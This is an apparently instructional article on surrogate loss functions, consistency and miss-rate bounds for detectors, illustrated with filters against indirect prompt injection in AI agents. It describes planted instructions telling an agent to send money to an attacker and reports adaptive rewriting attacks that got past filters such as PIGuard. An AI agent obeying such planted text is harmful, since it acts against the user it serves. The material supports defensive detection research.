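# Surrogate losses for detectors whose inputs are chosen by an attacker

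## What should a detector minimise, and why can it not do so directly?

A detector is a program, such as a spam filter, malware scanner or network intrusion detector, that classifies each input as malicious or benign. Engineers usually build a modern detector by collecting examples whose class they know, choosing a formula with many adjustable numbers (its weights), and running an algorithm that searches for the weights with the smallest error on those examples. A loss function measures this error. Ideally it would count wrong decisions, but no practical algorithm can minimise that count in general, so engineers minimise a more tractable function, called a surrogate loss. Theory often gives an upper limit on the number of wrong decisions when the surrogate loss is low. Most of that theory assumes that the inputs come from a fixed source, and attackers break this assumption when they study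 a detector and disguise their inputs to get past it.

### A filter for malicious text

The example used throughout is indirect prompt injection, an attack on AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user by calling tools such as email or online banking. Agents read web pages and documents written by strangers, and an attacker can plant an instruction there, for instance to send money to the attacker's account. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a filter that checks each sentence of such a document and deletes those it classes as malicious before the agent reads the rest.

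Here an input x is a sentence together with the user's request and the surrounding text, and its true label y is +1 if the input is malicious and -1 if it is benign. The filter computes a score f(x) and flags the input when the score is above a threshold of 0. The formula p(x) = 1/(1+exp(-f(x))) turns the score into an estimated probability that x is malicious. A score of 0 gives p(x) = 0.5, so this threshold is equivalent to the probability threshold of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues use by default.

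The estimate p(x) differs from eta(x), the true probability that x is malicious. eta(x) need not be 0 or 1, because the filter works from a list of 2,048 numbers that summarise the sentence and its context, and a harmless sentence and a harmful one may have nearly the same summary. If 70% of the inputs that look like x are malicious, flagging x is the best decision, but it will still be wrong 30% of the time.

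A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a malicious input that it does not flag, and a false alarm is a benign input that it does flag. The 0-1 loss is 1 for either error and 0 for a correct decision, so its average is the error rate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of inputs, from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the available examples. Nobody can observe the whole population, so training can only lower the empirical risk, in the hope that the risk falls too.

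The margin m = y f(x) combines the label and the score into one number. A malicious sentence with a score of 2.5 and a benign one with a score of -2.5 both have a margin of 2.5. The margin is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size is the score's distance from the threshold.

A detector's objective has to penalise false alarms as well as misses, even if the person running it cares mostly about misses. Minimising the miss rate alone has a useless solution: f(x) = 1 for every x, which flags everything and gives a miss rate of zero. Some real filters come close to this. Liu and colleagues tested a filter from the company Protect AI on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long agent tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. With no attack present, the agent completed none of its tasks, compared with 46.7% without a filter. Their own filter did something similar when they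 withheld the surrounding text from it. The success rate of an attacker who adjusted to the filter fell from 8.6% to 4.9%, but task completion without an attack fell from 36.7% to 16.7%, and they attributed the lower attack rate to excessive filtering. The 0-1 loss penalises both errors equally, and weights can change the ratio.

### Why the error rate resists training

Detectors are usually trained by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the filter gives a malicious sentence a score of -0.8, which is a miss. A small change in the weights might raise the score to -0.79, but the sentence is still a miss and the error count is the same, so the slope is zero. The count changes only when a score crosses 0, and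 there it jumps, so it has no slope at that point. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) describes the gradients as "zero everywhere they exist". *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that a gradient method applied to the error count therefore stays where it started.

Minimising the count of errors directly is hard for any algorithm, not only gradient descent. For linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features, the problem is NP-hard: an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Finding an approximate solution is NP-hard too. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, consider examples with yes-or-no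 features and rules of the form "feature A is present and feature B is absent". They prove that even when some rule of this kind labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding a linear classifier that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. Every such rule is itself a linear classifier, so one that is right 99% of the time exists. Giving every example the more common label already gets at least half of them right, so the result could hardly be made stronger. Earlier proofs were much weaker; one ruled out only fast algorithms that come within a factor of 261/262 of the best possible agreement.

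These are worst-case theorems, and a particular collection of documents may be far easier than the examples in the proofs. If some linear classifier makes no errors on the data, simple algorithms find one quickly. The difficulty also depends on the number of features. He and Little give an exact algorithm for N examples with D features, and prove that it only needs to check the dividing planes that pass through D of the examples. Checking each plane against all N examples takes time that grows as N to the power D+1. With 150 examples and 3 features there are 551,300 such planes, and the search takes at most 1.2 seconds. The filter of Liu and colleagues has 2,048 features and 24,665 training examples, which would give more than 10^3,000 planes to check. Exact minimisation is infeasible for a detector of realistic size, even if it were linear.

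### Surrogate losses

A surrogate loss replaces the 0-1 loss in training with a function whose slope gradient descent can use. For classification it is usually a function of the margin alone. Liu and colleagues minimise cross-entropy, with extra weight on the rarer malicious class. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the true label. For a malicious input that is -ln p(x), which equals ln(1+exp(-f(x))); for a benign input it is -ln(1-p(x)), which equals ln(1+exp(f(x))). In terms of the margin m, both are ln(1+exp(-m)), which is why cross-entropy is also called logistic loss here. At the missed sentence with margin -0.8, the slope is about -0.69, so gradient descent pushes the score up even before the decision changes.

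The table compares it with three other surrogates. Support vector machines, a family of linear methods, use the hinge loss. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into one, uses the exponential loss. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) plots this loss beside the other two. The ramp loss is a hinge loss capped at 1, and is one of a family that *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) calls margin losses.

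| Loss | Formula in the margin m | m = -1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | Convex? | Never below the 0-1 loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | (the target itself) |
| Hinge | max(0, 1-m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | ln(1+exp(-m)) | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | yes | no |
| Logistic divided by ln 2 | ln(1+exp(-m)) / ln 2 | 1.895 | 1 | 0.452 | yes | yes |
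| Exponential | exp(-m) | 2.718 | 1 | 0.368 | yes | yes |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, 1-m)) | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

By convention, the table counts a margin of 0 as an error under the 0-1 loss, as Bartlett and colleagues do in their definition of the loss. The filter does not flag an input that scores exactly 0, which is a miss if the input is malicious but correct if it is benign. The table counts both cases as errors.

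The last column matters because, when the surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, the error rate on the training set cannot exceed the average surrogate loss there. *Supervised Classification* (2017) gives this reason for choosing such a function. Plain cross-entropy narrowly fails the condition, because for margins between about -0.54 and 0 the decision is wrong but the loss is less than 1. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) fixes this, and it does not change which weights are best because it scales every value by the same constant.

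### Convexity and Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For the line between margins -1 and 1, the height at margin 0 is the average of the loss at those two margins. Using the values in the table, this average is 1 for the hinge loss, 0.813 for the logistic loss and 1.543 for the exponential loss, and their values at 0 are no higher, at 1, 0.693 and 1. The ramp loss is not convex, because its average is 0.5 and its value at 0 is 1. One such check cannot prove that a function is convex, but the other three losses are convex because the logistic and exponential curves bend upwards at every margin and the hinge is the larger of two straight lines.

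Jensen's inequality extends the definition from two points to any average. If φ is convex, the average of φ(m) over a collection of margins is at least φ of the average margin:

average of φ(m) ≥ φ(average of m).

Under the logistic loss, a malicious sentence missed with margin -1 has a loss of 1.313, and one caught with margin 3 has a loss of 0.049, so their average loss is 0.681. Their average margin is 1, where the loss is only 0.313. Computing the loss from the average margin therefore gives less than half the true average loss, because the caught sentence's large margin offsets the missed sentence's negative one.

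Convexity also makes some detectors easy to train. In a linear detector the score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b a constant. For a fixed example, the margin is then a linear function of the weights. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions, so the whole training loss is convex in the weights, as Bartlett and colleagues note. If no small change to the weights reduces a convex loss, no larger change does either. With the hinge loss and a linear predictor, training is typically a convex quadratic problem, for which specialists have designed dedicated algorithms, according to *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017). These algorithms minimise the surrogate, but the resulting linear classifier need not be the one with the fewest errors, as *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*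 (2015) cautions.

None of this carries over to neural networks, because their score is not linear in the weights. For example, a network with two weights in a chain computes f(x) = a·b·x, so its margin on a single malicious input x = 1 is a·b. The weights (2, 2) and (-2, -2) both give a margin of 4 and a logistic loss of 0.018. Halfway between them, the weights (0, 0) give a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. If the loss were convex in the weights, it could be at most 0.018 there, so it is convex only in the score. In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced "nonconvex methods, such as neural networks", but neural networks have since returned. The filter of Liu and colleagues, for instance, is a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained with cross-entropy. For such a detector, "convex loss" means convex in the score, which does not guarantee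 that training reaches the lowest loss.

### Inputs that depend on the detector

In the examples so far, changing the weights changed the decisions but not the inputs, and the risk was an average over a population that did not depend on f. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs in response to the deployed detector, so the population now depends on f. The attacker can do this without knowing the weights. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the attacker was another language model, which rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds and learned after each attempt whether the attack had worked. One existing filter, PIGuard, had stopped every attack from a fixed set on AgentDojo, a benchmark of shorter tasks. With its weights unchanged, 26.7% of attacks using the rewritten instructions succeeded. For Liu and colleagues' own filter, before any hardening, the success rate rose from 0% to 8%. The attack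 success rate is not quite the miss rate, since the agent sometimes ignores an instruction that the filter missed, but the increases still indicate that both filters missed more attacks.

Let the attack set A(x) be all the inputs an attacker can reach from x. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, call it an uncertainty set. Theorists usually take A(x) to be the ball of all inputs within a distance epsilon of x, because a ball is easy to analyse. For malicious text, the relevant set is every rewording that would still make the agent obey. Liu and colleagues object that, for two texts, being close as lists of numbers is not the same as having the same meaning.

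The robust error is the error rate when an input x counts as an error if the detector would decide wrongly on any member of its attack set A(x). Suppose that inputs are single numbers and that f(x) = x. Two malicious inputs lie at 0.3 and 2, and two benign ones at -0.2 and -1. The detector gets all four right. Now let epsilon be 0.5. The malicious input at 0.3 can move down to -0.2, where the detector misses it, and the benign input at -0.2 can move up to 0.3, where it causes a false alarm, so the robust error is 50%. The standard definition, which Frank uses, as do Bao and colleagues, lets benign inputs move too. In the text filter only the attacker's sentences move, so each benign input's attack set contains only itself. With that restriction, the robust error in the numerical example is 25%.

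Since x belongs to its own attack set, the robust error is never below the ordinary error rate. It is also a worst case, and an attacker with six attempts and no view of the weights may not find the worst member of a large set, so a test with such an attacker can understate it. A defender who wants a low robust error faces the problem

minimise over f the average of [ max over x' in A(x) of the 0-1 loss of f at (x', y) ].

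The attacker is "adaptive" because the maximum is inside the minimisation, so the attacker chooses the input after the defender has fixed f. The 0-1 loss is no easier to minimise here than before, so in adversarial training defenders again replace it with a surrogate, this time inside the maximum.

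## How many misses can there be when cross-entropy is low?

Adversarial training relies on a low surrogate loss keeping errors rare, so it helps to know how far this is true of inputs that nobody moves. For cross-entropy and misses, a short calculation gives the answer. Take N malicious inputs and write p_1, ..., p_N for the probabilities that the detector gives to their true label, malicious. Their average cross-entropy is

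L = average of -ln p_i.

Suppose L = 0.05. If the detector flags each input at random with probability p_i, it misses at most 4.9% of them on average. If it flags exactly the inputs with p_i above 0.5, it misses at most 7.2%. The derivations use nothing about the detector except these N probabilities.

### Flagging at random

Real detectors, such as the filter of Liu and colleagues, usually apply a threshold. Flagging each input at random with probability p is easier to analyse, because the chance of a miss then changes smoothly with p. A malicious input gets through with probability 1-p, so the expected miss rate is the average of 1-p_i over the malicious inputs.

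The derivation starts with a single input. The curve ln z bends downwards, so it never rises above its tangent at z = 1, which is the line z-1. Therefore ln p ≤ p-1, and changing the signs gives

1-p ≤ -ln p.

At p = 0.95 the two sides are 0.050 and 0.051. At p = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.693, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 4.61, so the inequality is tight only for inputs that the detector is nearly sure to flag. Averaging both sides over the N inputs shows that the expected miss rate is at most L. *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (Yang, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same inequality to prove this bound for a classifier with any number of classes that draws its label at random from its own probabilities. The paper averages over all classes, so for a detector its bound covers false alarms as well as misses.

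Jensen's inequality gives a tighter limit. The function -ln p is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average p:

L = average of -ln p_i ≥ -ln(average of p_i).

Rearranging, the average of p_i is at least exp(-L), and so

expected miss rate ≤ 1-exp(-L).

For L = 0.05, the limit from Jensen's inequality is 4.9%, barely better than the 5% from the simpler argument. The gap widens as L grows, and at L = 1 the simpler limit is 100%, which rules nothing out, while Jensen's inequality gives 63.2%. Uğur, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi (2018) give both results in an appendix to *Vector Gaussian CEO Problem Under Logarithmic Loss and Applications*, a paper on data compression that includes a classifier working from compressed observations. They define the error as one minus the average probability of the true label, which for malicious inputs is the expected miss rate.

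The Jensen bound is the tightest possible given only L, because some detectors reach it. If every p_i is exp(-0.05), or about 0.951, then L is 0.05 and the expected miss rate is about 4.9%, which equals the bound. Since exp(-L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities, the bound is a form of the rule that an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric one.

The proof holds for any inputs, including ones an attacker wrote, as long as L is the average over those same inputs. A value of L measured on one collection does not limit the misses on another. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about error rates, that a network with a small error rate under one distribution of inputs may have a large one under a very different distribution.

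### Flagging above a threshold

Now let the detector flag an input only if p is above a threshold t. Every missed input has p at or below t, so its loss is at least ln(1/t). If a share s of the inputs are misses, they contribute at least s ln(1/t) to the average loss, and the other inputs cannot contribute less than zero. So L ≥ s ln(1/t), which gives

share missed ≤ L / ln(1/t).

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which limits how many of a set of non-negative numbers can be far above their average. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, also combines Markov's inequality with cross-entropy. For t = 0.5, the divisor is ln 2, or 0.693, so L = 0.05 gives a limit of 7.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the limit to 2.2%, and raising it to 0.9 increases it to 47.5%. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, which L does not measure because it covers only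 malicious inputs.

| Average cross-entropy L | Random flagging: L | Random flagging: 1-exp(-L) | Threshold 0.5: L / ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.2 | 20.0% | 18.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 39.3% | 72.1% |
| 1 | no limit | 63.2% | no limit |

Frank states a general result for surrogate losses that agrees with the last column. If some detector makes no errors, any detector's error rate is at most its average surrogate loss divided by the loss at margin 0. For cross-entropy, the loss at margin 0 is ln 2, and a set with only malicious inputs meets the condition because the detector that flags everything makes no errors on it. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives cross-entropy as an example of an upper bound on the classification error. With natural logarithms and two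 classes, this is true only after dividing the cross-entropy by ln 2.

Yang and colleagues derive a weaker limit for a classifier that always outputs its most probable label. Their limit is the loss multiplied by the number of classes, so for a detector, which has two classes, it is 2L, or 10% when L is 0.05. Their derivation compares the threshold detector with random flagging. An input that the threshold detector misses has p of at most 0.5, so random flagging would miss it at least half the time. The threshold detector therefore misses at most twice as many inputs as random flagging is expected to miss. Deriving the limit directly from the loss, without random flagging, replaces the factor of 2 with 1/ln 2, about 1.44.

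Random flagging can miss more than a fixed threshold or less, depending on the probabilities. If every p_i is 0.951, random flagging misses 4.9% on average and a threshold of 0.5 misses nothing. If 7.2% of the inputs have p_i = 0.5 and the rest have p_i very close to 1, the threshold misses that 7.2% and random flagging misses half of it on average. L is about 0.05 in both cases. *PACMAN* (2021), which studies the mismatch between accuracy and log loss, proves bounds for randomly drawn labels and extends them to fixed decisions by assuming that fixed decisions have roughly the same error or less. That assumption is reasonable when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but in the second case the threshold's error is twice that of random flagging.

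### The chance of catching every input

The total loss over the set has a simple meaning of its own. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so

N L = -ln p_1 - ... - ln p_N = -ln(p_1 × ... × p_N).

If the detector makes a separate random draw for each input, the flags are independent, and the probability that it catches all N inputs is the product of the flag probabilities, exp(-N L). With 100 inputs and L = 0.05, this is 0.7%, even though the expected miss rate is at most 4.9%. Minimising cross-entropy on a set of malicious inputs therefore maximises the chance of no misses, which is a different aim from having few misses on average.

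The identity requires the detector's decisions to be independent, but the bounds on the average miss rate do not. Suppose the detector draws one random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose p is above it. With 100 inputs at p = 0.95, it catches all of them 95% of the time and none of them otherwise. If it drew a separate number for each input, it would catch all of them only 0.6% of the time. The expected miss rate is 5% in both cases.

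A threshold detector involves no chance, but a low enough total loss can still guarantee that it misses nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, each miss adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, so there can be no misses if N L is below ln 2. This requires L below 0.0069 for 100 inputs and below 0.00007 for 10,000. The bound on the share of misses does not depend on N in this way, so it allows individual inputs to be badly misclassified. When L is 0.05 over 100 inputs, one of them can have p as low as exp(-5), or 0.0067, if p is near 1 for all the others.

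### Two detectors that cross-entropy ranks the wrong way round

Suppose two invented detectors score 100 malicious inputs. Detector A gives 99 of them p = 0.999 and the last one p = 0.000001. Detector B gives all 100 p = 0.95.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy L | 0.139 | 0.051 |
| Expected miss rate, random flagging | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Limit from Jensen's inequality | 13.0% | 5.0% |
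| Miss rate at threshold 0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Limit at threshold 0.5 | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Chance of catching all 100, independent flags | 0.00009% | 0.6% |

B has the lower cross-entropy, so training would favour it, although A misses less than a quarter as many inputs on average under random flagging. The two measures rank A and B differently because -ln p is convex. Its slope is -1/p, so a small change in p alters the loss far more near p = 0 than near p = 1. Going from A to B lowers p from 0.999 to 0.95 on 99 inputs, which adds 4.98 to the total loss, and raises p from 0.000001 to 0.95 on the remaining input, which removes 13.76. The same move adds 4.85 expected misses and removes 0.95, because equal changes in p count equally towards expected misses.

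The ranking depends on the p that A gives the weak input. If p were 0.01, A would have the lower cross-entropy; the two detectors tie when p is about 0.0065. Lowering p further has almost no effect on A's miss rate but raises L without limit. At p = 10^-60, the Jensen bound for A would be 75%, but the expected miss rate would still be 1.1%.

Whether B is worse depends on how the detector will be used. With a threshold of 0.5, B catches all 100 inputs and A misses one. B is also far more likely to catch all 100 if inputs are flagged independently at random. A's better average would matter little against an attacker who found its weak input and sent it repeatedly. But with a threshold of 0.96, B would miss all 100 inputs and A would still miss one.

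For a given N and L, the expected miss rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. An input with loss u has a chance 1-exp(-u) of a random miss. This curve flattens as u grows, so the expected number of misses falls as the loss is concentrated on fewer inputs, and is lowest when one input has all of it. With 100 inputs and L = 0.05, the expected miss rate lies between 0.99%, when one input has all the loss, and 4.9%, when all inputs share it equally. Detector A is close to the lower limit for its own value of L, and B is exactly at the upper one.

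Capping the loss is one way to limit the influence of a single input. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) does this for a theoretical purpose, by mixing a small share α of the uniform distribution into the classifier's probabilities. With two classes, p becomes (1-α)p + α/2, and the loss cannot exceed ln(2/α). Taking α = 0.02 caps the loss at 4.6. A's average loss falls to 0.057 and B's rises to 0.061, so the ranking now agrees with the expected miss rate. The Jensen bound for A drops from 13.0% to 5.5%. However, a detector that flagged inputs with the mixed probabilities would miss 2.1% of the inputs instead of 1.1%. The capped loss is also no longer convex in the score, because a convex function of the score that stays between two limits must be constant.

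### Real detectors and mixed averages

Some real detectors distribute their probabilities much as detector A does, though with many more misses. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three publicly available prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, on fixed sets of attacks. It reports the average of 1-p over the attacks, which is the expected miss rate under random flagging, and the average of (1-p)². For ProtectAI-v2 on attacks typed directly as prompts, these are 0.588 and 0.579. Their difference, 0.009, is the average of p(1-p), which is small only if nearly every p is close to 0 or 1. If all the attacks had the same p, the difference would be 0.242.

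Biswas also reports that the missed attacks had an average 1-p between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. These values had to be high because the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, and any input below a threshold of 0.028 has a 1-p above 0.972. The comparison of the two averages is better evidence because it does not involve the threshold.

The published numbers do not include cross-entropy, but they imply a minimum for it. On a set of 396 jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its rules, ProtectAI-v2 missed 54 at its threshold of 0.028. The average p over those 54 was about 0.005. By Jensen's inequality, their average loss was at least 5.2, so L over all 396 was at least 0.71, even if p was 1 for every attack the detector caught. The Jensen bound is then at least 51%, which is at least three times the expected miss rate of 16.9%.

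A high cross-entropy can also come from scores that are in the right order but on the wrong scale. Biswas had a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge whether documents contained injected instructions. On instructions that changed the form of a model's output, for example by having it reply in code, the average of 1-p was 0.992, which implies an L of at least 4.7. At a threshold chosen on other data, the judge missed 80.5% of these attacks. Yet a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen benign document about 91% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. So although the bounds show that low cross-entropy limits misses, a high value does not prove that a detector cannot separate the classes.

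They also require an average over malicious inputs alone, but the loss that a training program displays is usually an average over both classes. If a share π of the data is malicious and the overall average loss is T, the malicious inputs contribute πL to T, so we know only that L ≤ T/π. This bound is loose when malicious inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of the data is malicious and a detector gives p = 0.01 for every input. Its overall cross-entropy is only 0.056, but L is 4.6 on the malicious inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, it never flags anything.

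Biswas found the same dilution in calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies. On a test with 778 benign documents and 60 containing hidden harmful instructions, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model's error was 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m confident misses among N inputs can add at most m/N to the overall error, so their effect shrinks towards zero as benign inputs are added. Cross-entropy is somewhat more sensitive to misses, because one miss can add an arbitrarily large amount if its p is small enough.

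## Does minimising a surrogate lead to the best detector on fixed data?

An upper bound on the error rate is useful when the surrogate loss is close to zero, but the loss may never get that low on a mixture of malicious and benign inputs. Suppose eta(x) = 0.7 for every input. The best policy is to flag everything, which is wrong 30% of the time. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.611, from a detector with p(x) = 0.7 everywhere, and dividing it by ln 2 gives an upper bound of 88% on the error rate. This bound doesn't rule out the worst policy, flagging nothing, which is wrong 70% of the time.

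When no detector reaches zero error, it is useful to compare a detector's error rate with the lowest that any detector could have. The difference is the detector's excess error. Its excess surrogate risk is its expected surrogate loss minus the lowest possible expected surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution of inputs, driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess error to zero. A surrogate can be an upper bound on the 0-1 loss without being consistent, as an example below shows.

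Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: the training sample is finite, the detector must come from a limited class of functions, and a surrogate replaces the 0-1 loss. To study the third alone, they assume the whole population is available and f can be any function. The results below make the same assumptions, except in the last part of the section.

### The conditional risk

Let φ(m) be the surrogate loss at margin m. If the detector gives an input the score a, the margin is a if the input is malicious and -a if it is benign. The expected loss at that input is therefore

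C(eta, a) = eta φ(a) + (1-eta) φ(-a),

which is the conditional risk. The surrogate risk of a detector is the average of C(eta(x), f(x)) over all inputs. Since f can be any function, its score at one input does not restrict its score at another, and the best detector simply minimises C at each input separately.

For the 0-1 loss, the conditional risk C is 1-eta if the detector flags the input and eta if it does not, so flagging is better exactly when eta is above 1/2. For cross-entropy, the slope of C with respect to the score is p-eta, so C is lowest when p = eta. At eta = 0.7, the lowest C is 0.611, at a score of 0.85. C is 0.693 at a score of 0 and higher at every negative score.

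A loss is calibrated if this holds in general: whenever eta differs from 1/2, scores on the wrong side of 0 cannot bring C down to its lowest value or arbitrarily close to it. Bartlett and colleagues prove that calibrated losses and consistent losses are the same thing when the inputs are fixed. (Once an attacker can move inputs, the scores at neighbouring inputs matter too, and no convex loss is consistent for every distribution, as Frank notes.)

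### A test for convex losses

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss φ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at margin 0 and its slope there is negative.

To see why this is enough, suppose that eta is above 1/2 at some input and that φ has slope -s at 0. Raising the score slightly from 0 lowers the expected loss from the malicious label at the rate eta·s and raises the expected loss from the benign label at the rate (1-eta)·s. The first rate is larger, so some positive score has a lower conditional risk than 0 does. The conditional risk C is convex in the score because φ is convex, and it slopes downwards at 0, so every negative score has a higher risk than 0 does. The argument for eta below 1/2 is symmetric.

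If φ has a corner at 0, the two rates involve different slopes and the argument fails. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals exp(-2m) for margins up to 0 and exp(-m) above. This loss is convex, decreasing and never below the 0-1 loss. Its slope is -2 just below 0 and -1 just above. At eta = 0.6, raising the score from 0 lowers the malicious part of C at the rate 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 but raises the benign part at the rate 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The best score is therefore exactly 0, as it is for every eta between 1/3 and 2/3. At eta = 0.6, a score of -0.001 has an excess surrogate risk of only 0.0008, but the detector does not flag the input and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. Moving the score closer to 0 from below makes the excess surrogate risk as small as we like but leaves the excess error at 20 percentage points. Flagging inputs that score exactly 0 would not help,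 because at eta = 0.4 a score of +0.001 has the same small excess surrogate risk, and the detector flags the input and is again wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%.

The logistic and exponential losses pass the test, with slopes of -1/2 and -1 at margin 0. The hinge loss also passes, because its corner is at margin 1, so it is differentiable at 0, with a slope of -1. The ramp loss is not convex, so the test does not cover it, but it is consistent by a separate criterion that Frank gives for non-convex losses.

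### From excess loss to excess error

Consistency only describes what happens in the limit. Training stops at some positive excess surrogate risk, and a defender would like to know how much excess error that allows. Bartlett and colleagues answer this with a function Ψ, which they define for any loss. For a convex, consistent loss it is

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) - H((1+θ)/2),

where H(eta) is the lowest value of C(eta, a) over all scores a.

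Here θ is the amount by which a wrong decision at one input raises the probability of an error. At eta = 0.7, the wrong decision raises it from 0.3 to 0.7, so θ = 0.4. In general, θ = |2 eta - 1|. A wrong decision also raises the conditional surrogate risk by at least φ(0) - H(eta), since no score on the wrong side of 0 has a conditional risk below φ(0). Ψ expresses this minimum increase in terms of θ.

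This gives a bound at each input, and Jensen's inequality carries it to the average. Let e(x) be |2 eta(x) - 1| where the detector makes the worse decision and 0 where it makes the better one, so that the excess error is the average of e(x). Ψ is convex and Ψ(0) = 0. Therefore

Ψ(excess error) = Ψ(average of e(x)) ≤ average of Ψ(e(x)) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second is the bound at each input. Suppose that a detector trained with cross-entropy makes the wrong decision on half of the inputs, all with eta = 0.6, and the right decision on the rest. Its excess error is 0.1, and Ψ(0.1) is 0.0050. The average of Ψ(e(x)) is half of Ψ(0.2), or 0.0101, so its excess surrogate risk is at least twice the minimum given by the final bound. Jensen's inequality is an equality when e(x) is the same at every input.

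For the hinge loss, C(eta, a) = 1 - (2 eta - 1)a for scores between -1 and 1, which is a straight line. If eta is above 1/2, its lowest point is at a = 1, where C = 2(1-eta). Substituting eta = (1+θ)/2 gives H = 1-θ, and since φ(0) = 1,

Ψ(θ) = θ.

The excess error is therefore at most the excess hinge risk.

For cross-entropy, the lowest conditional risk is at p = eta, so H(eta) = -eta ln eta - (1-eta) ln(1-eta), and φ(0) = ln 2. Substituting gives

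Ψ(θ) = ½[(1+θ) ln(1+θ) + (1-θ) ln(1-θ)].

Both Ψ and its slope are 0 at θ = 0, and its second derivative is 1/(1-θ²), which is never below 1. So Ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, and

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

If the excess log loss is 0.005, the excess error is at most √0.01 = 0.10. This limit is far weaker than the 0.005 for the same excess hinge risk, but it cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, if eta is 0.55 everywhere and the detector gives every input a score of 0, it flags nothing and is wrong 55% of the time, while the lowest possible error is 45%. Its log loss is 0.6931, which is only 0.005 above the minimum of 0.6881. Bartlett and colleagues prove that Ψ is the best possible function of its kind for any loss, because for every θ some distribution and detector come arbitrarily close to the limit.

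All these bounds concern the excess, which a training program cannot display. A log loss of 0.2 on new data could be the lowest possible for inputs that are hard to tell apart, or it could be 0.2 above the lowest possible. Determining which is true requires knowing eta.

### Why smooth losses give a square root

The square root comes from inputs that are almost equally likely to be malicious or benign. If eta = 0.501, for example, then θ = 0.002, and a wrong decision raises the probability of error by 0.002 whichever surrogate is used. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1, however slight the majority, and a score of 0 raises the expected loss by 0.002. Under cross-entropy, the best score is only 0.004. C is curved and nearly flat around its lowest point, so a score of 0 raises the expected loss by only 0.000002.

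*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021) explains that, for a broad family of curved losses, the excess error of the wrong decision shrinks linearly as eta approaches 1/2, while the excess surrogate risk shrinks quadratically. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, prove that the rate is exactly a square root for any convex margin loss with a continuous second derivative, a negative slope at 0 and positive curvature there. In their proof, as eta moves away from 1/2, the best score grows in proportion to θ, and the depth of the curve below its value at 0 grows with the square of that score.

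Earlier work had suggested that any smooth convex loss would have this drawback. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, found a way round it, with a recipe that builds the 0-1 loss into the surrogate. Applied to cross-entropy with two classes, the recipe in effect cuts the logistic curve at margin 0, moves the two halves apart and joins them with a straight line:

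- for margins between -1 and 1, φ(m) = ln 2 + (1-m)/2;
- for margins above 1, φ(m) = ln(1+exp(1-m));
- for margins below -1, φ(m) = 1 + ln(1+exp(-1-m)).

The slopes match where the pieces meet, so the loss is smooth as well as convex. Its curvature at 0 is zero, so the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not apply. The excess error is at most twice the excess surrogate risk, so if the excess surrogate risk is 0.005, the excess error is at most 0.01.

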